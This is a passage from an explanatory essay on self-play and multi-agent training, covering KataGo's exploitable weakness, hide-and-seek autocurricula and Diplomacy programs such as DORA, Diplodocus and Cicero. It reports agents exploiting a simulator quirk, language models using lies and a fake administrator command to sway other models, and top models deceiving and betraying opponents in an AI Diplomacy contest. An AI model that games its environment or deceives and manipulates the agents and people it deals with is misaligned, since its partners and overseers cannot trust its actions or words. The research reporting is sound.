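In Go Magic's March 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that the added examples have enabled KataGo to correctly evaluate the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the research problem unsolved. Fights between groups vary in the number of liberties, the size of the eyes and the number of groups involved. These features combine in far too many ways for anyone to list, so some combination will always be missing from the data. He observed that people can often grasp the idea after a few examples.

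KataGo moved to transformer networks in summer 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This improves average strength, but finding out whether the new networks are also less exploitable requires testing them against attackers trained specifically to beat them. The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, before the switch to transformers.

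### What an opponent in a real conflict could do

Go meets all the conditions that self-play needs, yet tens of millions of games of self-play did not expose this weakness in KataGo. A program trained on simulated wars would face far more situations missing from its training, and its developers could not add examples of situations nobody had thought of. Human opponents would also have a strong reason to look for such gaps, since surprise matters more in a war than in a friendly game.

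But finding the weakness in KataGo took an unusual amount of practice. The cyclic attacker trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one high-end graphics processor, playing a series of frozen KataGo versions that did not learn from defeat. An army cannot fight the same general thousands of times, and a general who loses a battle will probably change the plan. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, and they propose programs that keep updating as an attacker adapts. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before the trained attacker did. Most, though, were using it to practise or to analyse games, not looking for weaknesses.

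Exploiting a known weakness is much easier than finding one. Pelrine needed only game records to do it, and the attack worked on programs whose code he and other players could not inspect. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. In a conflict, an opponent with a stolen copy of a strategic program, or with a similarly trained program, could practise against it in private and need only one real attempt.

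A program with such a gap is unreliable but not harmless. KataGo still defeats nearly everyone who does not know how to exploit the gap, and an AI strategist with a comparable flaw could do great damage before anyone found it.

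## How competition creates new problems for learners, and why it stops

KataGo never learned to defend rings of stones reliably because the copies it played against seldom attacked them. A program in self-play practises only on the problems its opponents create, so its progress depends on whether those problems keep changing.

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) use the word *autocurriculum* for a sequence of new challenges that learners create for one another by adapting. They offer the idea as a response to what they call the "problem problem": an AI becomes only as clever as its environment requires, and people have to build each new environment by hand, which takes about as much work as designing a video game.

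One example is a person alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and anyone who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the puzzle into Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. Each player's improvement creates harder problems for the other, without anyone having to design them.

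Leibo and colleagues distinguish challenges that come from rivals from those that arise within a group. Suppose a village shares a fishery. Each fisher gains by catching a little more, until the fish run out. The village can appoint watchmen, but someone has to pay and supervise them, and everyone would prefer to leave that to the neighbours. Solving one problem of cooperation tends to create another. Chess and Go provide only challenges from rivals, whereas a government at war also has to hold its army and alliances together.

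### Six stages of hide-and-seek

The best-known experiment on autocurricula is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). It placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of them. After that, the hiders scored +1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

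| Stage | Games played so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 3 | About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 4 | About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 5 | About 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes |
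| 6 | Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage to be the last, since it seemed to leave the seekers without a usable tool. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. They were exploiting a quirk of the simulator, which lets an agent push itself along even when its feet are off the ground, taking any box it is gripping with it. A real box would stay where it was, so the hiders' defense against box riding would not help them against opponents who obey ordinary physics.

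In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the still-immobile seekers into a corner and boxed them in. The designers had not thought of this strategy, which broke no rules and exploited no flaw in the physics.

The sequence of stages also depended on the scale of training. By default, the program updated its network on batches of 64,000 short stretches of play. In a test of batch sizes, agents trained this way reached ramp defence after 132 million games and 34 hours. Halving the batch made little difference to the number of games needed, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 the agents never reached that stage. A team with less computing power might therefore have concluded that agents could learn little from the game. Training also relied on a view of the whole space,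 which nobody has during a real war. The part of the system that forecast rewards could see everything, including objects hidden from the agents. Without this help, the agents never got past using ramps with the same amount of computing.

The number of stages also depended on what varied in the environment. With random walls and starting positions, all six stages appeared even when each side had one player and the boxes were always the same. Without walls, teams of varying size reached only four stages, and teams of one reached only two.

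Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything more general by giving them five new tasks with the same objects and controls. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from scratch and agents that had practised by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and moving boxes to marked sites. They were slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight. Although hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games, the hide-and-seek agents learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch.

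Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later agents on tests of handling objects. Several rounds of strategy and counter-strategy had produced little general skill with boxes, even though the physics had not changed. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network had stored its skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse. Memory did improve, and the final agents scored 20 per cent higher than the first-stage agents at returning to the start.

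### Cycles and forgetting

A learner in an autocurriculum can keep beating its previous self after it has stopped learning anything new. Suppose a game has four strategies, and the table below shows the row player's results.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **C** | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **D** | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Strategies A, B and C form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and strategy D beats all three. A program that plays A looks for a strategy that beats its latest copy. Both C and D beat A, but if C is easier to find, the program switches to C. For the same reason, it then moves to B and back to A, so it ends up where it started even though it has won every round of training.

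A longer memory helps prevent cycling. If the program has to beat both A and C, it can't choose B, which loses to A, so it has to find D. Larger cycles need more memory. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with five gestures, each of which beats two others, a program can still cycle forever if it remembers only its last two choices, but remembering three prevents this.

Cycles are a property of the game, but a learner can also get worse because it forgets how to beat old opponents. AlphaStar's league reduced this danger by keeping frozen copies of those opponents. Forgetting can be harmless, though. Leibo and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences of human Go, and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations.

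### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the number of old opponents a program needs depends on the program's level. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because very few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because there are many styles, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. Towards the top, the weaknesses disappear and the cycles shrink.

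The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each strategy has a number, which it encodes in its opening moves on its own half of the board. Each player then reads the other's number, looks up which of them is supposed to win, and loses on purpose if it is supposed to lose. No human would play like this, so the proof shows how large a game's cycles can be, but not how often they affect real players.

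To see the shape in practice, the researchers sampled about 1,000 programs of varying strength for each of several games, including Connect Four and a tiny version of Go, and had them play one another. They then sorted the strategies into layers. The top layer contains every strategy used in an equilibrium of the full table of results. The next layer contains those used in an equilibrium of the strategies that remain once the top layer is removed, and so on. If a training population contains a whole layer, any newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher layer, so training cannot just move around within the same one.

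This is the argument for training against a varied population. In the researchers' simulated training runs, small populations kept cycling, while those above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest strategies. The top's shape also explains why imitating people first can help. A program that starts from competent human play begins above the widest part of the top, so it needs fewer opponents to keep improving.

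All of these strategies came from programs, so in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play, using over a billion recorded games. Cycles were most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700, where most players are found, and rarer among weaker and stronger players. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles hold players back at those ratings, but the overlap alone is weak evidence that they do.

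Some games do not have the spinning-top shape. In Blotto, where two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, the number of strategies a player has to mix keeps growing as play gets stronger. In the Disc game, another artificial game, no population size prevented cycling. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people enjoy games in which practice pays off and several styles are viable, which would explain why popular games share the spinning-top shape. Nobody chose war for those qualities, and these experiments do not show what shape a real conflict has. Blotto resembles at least one part of military planning more closely than chess does.

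### When a game has nothing left to teach

Even a learner that avoids cycles and forgets nothing can stop finding new strategies. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their version of hide-and-seek would probably never go beyond its six stages. Leibo and colleagues expect competition in a game with few strategies to approach an equilibrium, at which neither side has a reason to change.

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) describes a contest between cooperators and free-riders. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot, which grows and is then shared equally, even with those who paid nothing. The researchers used language models to evolve written instructions for each side in turn. Over 30 generations, the cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free-riders' from 0.18 to 0.78, and the contest settled at that level.

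Competition might keep creating new problems for longer in a richer game. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Digital Red Queen* using Core War, a programming contest from 1984. Two or more small programs share a computer's memory, and each tries to crash the others by overwriting their instructions. The programs can rewrite themselves, and their language can express any computation, so the rules set no obvious limit on new strategies. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the programs and proposed changes to them. In each round, the researchers evolved a new champion to beat the previous ones.

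They first evolved programs against one human-written opponent each. Together, these programs beat or tied with 283 of 294 human designs, but the average program beat or tied with only 28 per cent. Training against a growing list of past champions produced more versatile programs, one of which beat 80 per cent of human designs. Training against ten earlier champions instead of one cut the number of three-way cycles by 77 per cent, as we would expect from the spinning-top argument.

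The 96 separate runs started from different programs but gradually converged on similar behaviour, and change within each run slowed down. Kumar and colleagues point out that some slowing is inevitable, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition, but they had not expected the runs to converge. The code stayed as varied as before, so evolution was finding different ways to write much the same strategy. The convergence was weak, and the fitted curves imply that it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. Still, an unlimited set of possible programs did not produce an unlimited variety of strategies, probably because the goal was always to keep running while the others crashed.

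Language models that set their own problems stall sooner. In one such method, R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another learns by solving them. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 49.1 on mathematics tests after three rounds but only 42.9 after five, because the question-writer kept rewording the same questions. Penalising repetition kept the scores rising for all five rounds, to 52.6. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also finds that the question-writer runs out of new problems early, and that standard measures of variety fail to detect this.

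### Varying the world

If a fixed game stops creating new problems, the designers can keep changing it. DeepMind tried this on a large scale with XLand, a generator of three-dimensional worlds that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) describe in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. A task in XLand combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. The goals combine simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "see the opponent", using *and*, *or* and *not*. A pair of goals can make the players rivals, partners or a little of both.

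Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn anything from them. The system therefore tried each candidate task ten times with the current agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. It kept the task if the random player did badly and the agent usually beat it but seldom scored highly. As the agent improved, the accepted tasks became harder and more competitive. Training ran through five generations, each of which began by imitating the best agent from the previous generation. In a test on the later generations, removing this task selection cut performance by about 65 per cent.

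The final agent earned some reward on every test task a human could solve. It could also play hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which it had not played in training, though it had practised games in which its goal was to see the other player. In one test, it had to reach a high platform without a ramp, a situation the generator never produced. It threw objects until a slab landed against the platform, froze the slab in place and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have thrown objects only out of habit when it did not know what to do.

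Stooke and colleagues call the process potentially open-ended, limited by the agent's network and by what XLand can express. XLand's objects came in four shapes and three colours, and a game had at most three players and lasted two minutes. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor that added rules by which objects could turn into other objects, and sometimes hid those rules from the players, who had to work them out by experiment. This is closer to a conflict with unclear rules, but the designers still decided what kinds of rule could exist.

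More recent work has found that training in varied environments does not make up for a lack of varied partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that an agent trained with copies of itself in many generated environments learns to cooperate better with unfamiliar partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, repeated this training in a game where two agents earn a reward only by meeting at one of two goals. The agents coped well with new goal positions, but their scores dropped with new partners because each agent had settled on conventions with its copies that the new partners did not share.

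Zhang, Liang and colleagues therefore trained a group of such agents separately, then trained a new agent to work with all of them in many different worlds. With new partners in new worlds, it scored about twice as much as the agent trained only with itself. They also had 73 people play Overcooked, a cooking game for two, with this agent and five others. The new agent earned the highest scores on both kitchen layouts, although it had never trained on either and four of the others had. Participants also found it the most adaptable. This is one of the strongest results so far for training on varied worlds and partners together, but the worlds differed only in how things were arranged at the start, and the actions, physics and reward were the same in all of them.

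Another approach removes the reward. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) released simulated creatures with no goal into worlds of up to a million squares, with populations above 60,000. Those that found enough food and water survived and left slightly altered copies of themselves. Long foraging trips and predation evolved, and some behaviours appeared only in large worlds. A designer can evidently leave out the payoff but must still set rules for what kills a creature and what feeds it, and those rules served as a payoff here. The list of actions was also fixed: rest, move, attack, eat and reproduce.

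The word "open-ended" can therefore mislead. In this field, it usually means that training has no final task, whereas in an open-ended conflict the possible actions and payoffs are unsettled. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) had a model watch videos of StarCraft battles and recommend what the agents should practise next. This helped. In one case the agents were losing every battle, but the model kept them on the same task and their win rate rose to about 80 per cent. However, the model's recommendations came from a fixed list of scenarios.

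### Human history as an autocurriculum

Leibo and colleagues suggest that human societies have escaped these limits because people continually create new "rules of the game", such as laws, markets and parliaments, that everyone else has to adapt to. A state can build a weapon nobody has faced before, or persuade others to outlaw one, whereas the agents in hide-and-seek could not invent a new tool or change what counted as being seen.

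Competition alone cannot explain this, because other animals compete too and their arms races often return to earlier strategies. Leibo and colleagues point to memory. People copy one another accurately and pass on what they learn, so a society need not rediscover an old answer when an old problem returns. Larger populations are also less likely to lose a skill when a single expert dies. This is similar to keeping old opponents in a training population, except that people can also build on what they have kept.

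This is a hypothesis about the past, supported by archaeology and by models of cultural change. The paper leaves open whether autocurricula can produce enough variety to solve the problem problem. It describes hints of institutions in simulations where some agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a shared resource. Those agents changed how they treated one another without changing the rules of the simulation.

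If the hypothesis is right, an accurate simulation of conflict would have to let its players change the simulation. Unlike in Go, a player could then invent a new kind of weapon or treaty that no existing rule covers, and the simulation would need some way to determine its effects. In human history, the real world determined the effects of such inventions, but that process was slow and happened only once.

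## Self-play and human conventions in Diplomacy

Two allied armies must each choose whether to attack north or south. Each ally gets 1 if they choose the same direction and 0 if they split up. The two joint plans are equally good, so the allies only need to agree on one.

In self-play, a program reaches this agreement with itself. If its copy attacks north with probability *q*, then attacking north scores *q* on average and attacking south scores 1 − *q*, so north is better whenever *q* is above one half. If the program happens to favor north early in training, that preference therefore grows until both copies always attack north, and the same happens with south. From then on the program scores 1 in every practice game, and those games give it no evidence that a partner might act differently. With a human ally who is used to attacking the other way, it would score 0.

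More computing power does not help, because the program already has a perfect score in self-play. Most games also contain many such choices. Two programs that learned separately will match on any one of them half the time, but they will match on all ten of ten independent choices only once in 1,024 attempts.

### Why equilibria do not mix

Chess and poker programs avoid this problem because policies from different equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are also in equilibrium with each other. Suppose such a game has value *v* to the first player and two equilibria, (*x*, *y*) and (*x′*, *y′*). Policy *x* guarantees the first player at least *v*, and *y′* limits the first player to at most *v*. If the players use *x* and *y′*, the first player therefore earns exactly *v*, and neither player can gain by switching. So *x* and *y′* are in equilibrium too, and a program can learn its half of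 any equilibrium without knowing which one its opponent has learned.

The allies' game lacks this property. "Both north" and "both south" are equilibria, but if one ally follows the first and the other follows the second, both get 0.

Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich studied this difference in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018). In each of their test games, self-play could settle on any one of several incompatible conventions. When they gave the learner a few observations of an existing group's behavior and trained it both to match that behavior and to earn a high payoff, it learned the group's convention.

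A small amount of human data can be enough because the learner works out most of the game by itself and needs people only to show which convention they use. If 90 per cent of people attack north, for example, a learner that watches three attacks and copies the majority will choose north 97 per cent of the time.

### Allies and support orders

Diplomacy poses the same problem on a much larger scale. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, on a map of 75 regions, 34 of which contain *supply centres*. A player who holds 18 supply centres wins. Each player starts with three or four units. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water.

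Two equally supported units that move to the same region block each other, so players rarely make much progress alone. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Two allies therefore have to agree on where to attack, which unit moves and which one supports it.

Most games end without an outright winner. Researchers then usually give each player a share of the score in proportion to the square of their supply centres. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they get 66, 23 and 11 per cent. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so Diplomacy is zero-sum across all seven players, and players of equal ability average 14.3 per cent. But any two players can both gain if a third loses.

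Much of the research uses *no-press* Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

### DORA

A year before their paper on human-regularised training, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues introduced DORA, a program that learned the game without any human data, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). The first difficulty was the number of possible actions. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a player may control up to 17 units, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn.

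DORA uses one neural network to propose plausible orders for each player and another to estimate the resulting scores. It then uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders and trains both networks on the result.

This could still miss a decisive order. In one position from the paper, France is doing well unless Austria plays one of two actions, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore takes a promising action, changes the orders of the units around one point on the map, and adds the best variation it finds to its list.

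The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top players of this version could practise against DORA without limit before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent in 13 games as France, the harder side. Correcting for luck lowers its overall average from 87 to 78 per cent, still well above its opponents' level.

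DORA was still easy to exploit. The researchers trained a copy of its networks to beat the original, and the copy won 90.5 per cent of its games. The copy won 85.8 per cent even when DORA could look for extra actions during play. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that when moves are simultaneous, attacking a fixed program is much easier than building one that is hard to exploit, because the attacker does not have to keep its own play unpredictable. As with KataGo, beating the best humans did not mean that DORA was close to an equilibrium.

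The failure in the seven-player game was different. In each test, one program played against six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
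| Program that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Program that started from human play | 0.5% |
| Program that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Program that started from human play | 2.2% |

A difference in strength alone does not explain these results, because the stronger agent should have done well alone among six copies of the other, and neither DORA nor SearchBot did. The two runs of DORA are even stronger evidence, since they used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Each run had probably settled on its own conventions.

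The program in the last four rows began with networks trained on human games. The researchers never updated its move-proposing network during self-play, so the program kept choosing from the kinds of orders people give. As a result, it did far better than DORA did against SearchBot, which also plays like a human. When it played among DORAs, it did almost as badly as the other programs.

### Penalising departures from human play

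Starting from human games is not enough if training then pulls the program away from them. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a program with a human starting point became worse at predicting human moves as self-play continued, when nothing held it back. Their solution was to apply a penalty throughout training. Each player *i* tries to maximise

$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

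The first term is the player's expected payoff from its policy *π* when the others use theirs. The policy *τ* imitates human players, and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, *D*, measures how far *π* departs from it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

This is zero when the two policies are identical. It is large when the program often chooses actions that people rarely choose.

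If people attack north 80 per cent of the time in the example of the two allies, always attacking north has a divergence of log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, and always attacking south has a divergence of log(1/0.2), or about 1.61. Both conventions have a payoff of 1, but with *λ* = 0.3 the northern one is worth 0.93 after the penalty and the southern one 0.52. The southern convention is no longer an equilibrium, and self-play settles on attacking north about 99 per cent of the time.

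A large *λ* keeps the program's play closer to people's, including their mistakes. At *λ* = 1, it attacks north only 90 per cent of the time, even though always doing so would score higher. If *λ* is too small, the original problem returns. At *λ* = 0.1, two copies that start out attacking south will keep doing so.

### Diplodocus against 62 people

When Diplodocus, the program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained in this way, predicts a turn, it treats each player's *λ* as coming from a range of values, so that some players stick closely to human habits and others calculate more freely. It then chooses its own orders with a low *λ*, so in effect it searches for a strong reply to roughly human play.

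The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a 200-game tournament of no-press Diplomacy with 62 human players. Each game had six people and one program. The players knew that one opponent was a machine but not which one, and the organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion.

The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent over 50 games each. They ranked first and third among the 43 human and machine participants who played at least five games. DORA, which was trained without human data, averaged 13 per cent and came 32nd, so it was about an average player in this group.

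The fourth program learned the best response to a fixed imitation of human play and came sixth with 23 per cent. The margins of error are wide, so the tournament alone does not show that Diplodocus was better than this simpler program or the best humans. Against a varied group of other programs, however, both versions of Diplodocus did clearly better than the simpler program, scoring 29 and 28 per cent to its 18. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the simpler program's play relied on opponents making too many blunders, because the imitation it trained against blundered more often than people do.

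Three experts also judged the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to work with.

Diplodocus found new strategies even though it stayed close to human play. Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert, describes some of them in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). As Germany, which people usually play as a land power, it relied mainly on its navy early in the game. In another game, it moved into an Austrian home centre early on, which players often treat as an act of war, and still finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra worked on Meta's next Diplomacy program, so he is not an independent judge, but his examples fit the method, which penalizes unusual moves but allows them when the benefit is large enough.

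### Cicero

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding. Self-play alone cannot prepare a program for these negotiations. Two copies of the program could use any word to mean any order, so they would almost certainly not learn English. Practising with varied partners, which worked in Overcooked, would not solve the problem. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that there are too many possible languages for any group of practice partners to cover.

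Meta AI's program Cicero (2022) combines a planner with a language model. The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what the other players will do. Like Diplodocus, it searches for an equilibrium with a penalty for departing from human play. It then chooses orders for Cicero and suitable orders for the player Cicero is talking to.

Cicero gives these planned orders, called *intents*, to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, along with the board and the conversation. The model writes a message that fits the plan. Filters then favour messages that make Cicero's intended move believable and encourage the other player to do something useful to Cicero. A reply can in turn change the planner's predictions.

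The language model had first learned from text on the internet. The researchers then trained it on 40,408 games from webDiplomacy.net containing 12.9 million messages. The records did not state what the players were planning, so the researchers inferred an intent for each message automatically. They also labelled each message with the sender's skill on a scale of one to five. During play, they set this label to five so that Cicero would imitate better players.

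Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. The other players did not know they were facing a program. Brown and colleagues withheld this partly because people treat machines differently. In the earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to identify the program to attack it.

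### Tactics and persuasion

The league results did not show whether Cicero won through its moves or its messages. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. They organised 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. This time, the players knew that Cicero was taking part.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 player slots, so we would expect it to win about 14 games if it were only as good as the people. Comparing Cicero with people who played the same power is more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0. As Turkey, it averaged 6.9 to their 1.1, but as Italy only 4.1 to their 3.9.

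To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before the conversation began. They counted a suggestion as successful if it was missing from the listener's original plan but appeared in the final orders. People and Cicero each made suggestions in about 8 per cent of their messages. People persuaded other people 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero. The software that detected these events made mistakes, but the gap is large.

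Cicero also broke commitments less often than people did. The software found broken commitments in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5 per cent of messages between people. The players nevertheless thought that Cicero lied twice as often as people did, and they lied to it more than to one another. They reported lying in roughly 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero (273 of about 5,150) and 2 per cent of their messages to one another (45 of about 2,280).

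Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games, the researchers replaced the messages with random ones from old games. The most useful kind of real message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones, a difference that could be due to chance, whereas playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

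This suggests that Cicero's results came mostly from its tactics, although the researchers did not repeat the test with people. Copies of Cicero already plan alike and may need few words to coordinate. A person might also refuse to cooperate with a player who sends nonsense, so sensible messages could matter more in games with people than they did in these games.

### General language models at the board

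Cicero needed a specialised planner, but researchers have since tested general language models on Diplomacy without training them for the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) gave each model a written description of the board, a list of legal orders and three rounds of negotiation per turn. Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters.

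Larger models generally did better, and even small ones could finish a game. But the models gave invalid orders 6 to 14 per cent of the time, despite having the list. Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three, after the researchers rewrote its instructions to explain the orders better and demand more aggressive play. A poor result in such a test may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model's ability.

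Negotiation did not always help the best models. OpenAI's o3 scored clearly higher than Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 when neither could send messages. When they could negotiate, o3's lead shrank enough that it could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships with its allies made it less likely to take their territory.

In a separate experiment, researchers placed one model in a position where every other power considered it an enemy, and told it to improve those relationships in a single round of talks. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey worked about as often as the best of these, and changed recipients' attitudes more than twice as much. The fake command would have been useless against people, but a program that practised only against language models could learn to rely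 on such tricks.

In 2025 the technology publication Every ran *AI Diplomacy*, in which 18 models competed against one another. The most successful models deceived and betrayed other players, while Anthropic's Claude models often pursued peace rather than victory. *DipLLM* (2025) reports that a language model fine-tuned on Diplomacy averaged a score of 23.0 per cent in no-press games against earlier programs, including Cicero. No program in that comparison used equilibrium search, which was part of what made Cicero strong.

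A language model could also serve as the simulator. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this by having models predict the next board after each turn. In one test, the models saw only one player's orders and had to guess how everyone else would act. The researchers then replayed that player's plan in the real game engine, where the opponents could respond. For every model tested, the plan succeeded less often in the real engine than in the simulation. A program trained in such a simulator would learn plans that work only because the simulated opponents are too accommodating.

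Most of the models in the negotiation tests date from 2025, and newer ones may play much better. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) studied many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret team tries to avoid detection, and found that recent models could carry out creative schemes together and bluff on the spot but were still limited in long-term strategy. However, these models also played only one another. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, in *Cooperate to Compete* (April 2026), still described language-model agents as "largely untested" in settings where they must cooperate for a while to win later.

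### The human record of real conflict

The webDiplomacy archive was unusually well suited to training. Its games shared a starting position and rules, so the same situations recurred with different players. The orders that followed each conversation showed who had kept their promises. The researchers could therefore learn what people say, what they usually mean by it and how they act afterwards.

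Records of real conflicts seldom offer data comparable to Cicero's 12.9 million messages. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which language models produced about 760,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. The record of one of the best-documented crises in history is therefore about 250,000 words long, and it covers only the American side of a single crisis.

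Other archives, including treaties, telegrams, memoirs and transcripts of negotiations, would add a great deal. But governments keep many of their plans secret for decades, and a negotiator's true intention may never appear in writing. The players also change, so a convention that American and Soviet diplomats shared in 1962 may mean nothing to an armed group today.

General language models can fill part of this gap because they have learned from human writing what people ordinarily mean by a threat, an apology or an offer of a ceasefire. Further training would need to keep them close to that usage, since rewarding results alone can cause language drift. They are less likely to have learned how a particular government signals that it is serious. Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments suggest that a few observations might be enough to learn this, if the program has already found the possible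 conventions. Self-play could find them in those games, but for a real conflict it would need a simulation in which the same conventions could arise.

The need for human data also depends on the kind of conflict. Two enemies with nothing to bargain over are much like France and Austria in the two-player game, where DORA beat top players without having seen a human game. Conflicts that involve alliances, ceasefires or peace talks are closer to the seven-player game, where DORA still did about as well as the average person. An AI strategist trained without human data would therefore be weaker, but it could still do harm.

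## Language drift in negotiation agents

In a simpler design than Cicero's, a single network plans moves and writes messages, and is rewarded for the deals it reaches. Such a network can learn English from human conversations and then lose it through self-play. In this process, called *language drift*, the agent's messages move away from ordinary human language or its meaning.

### Why a reward for deals does not protect English

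Suppose a sender uses a rule *s* to turn a situation *o* into a message, and a receiver uses a rule *r* to turn the message into an action. Both earn the reward *R*, which depends on the situation and the action. Now let *σ* be any reshuffling of the messages, such as one that exchanges "book" and "hat". If the sender applies it and the receiver reverses it, the reward is the same as before:

$$R\big(o,\ r(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(s(o))))\big) = R\big(o,\ r(s(o))\big)$$

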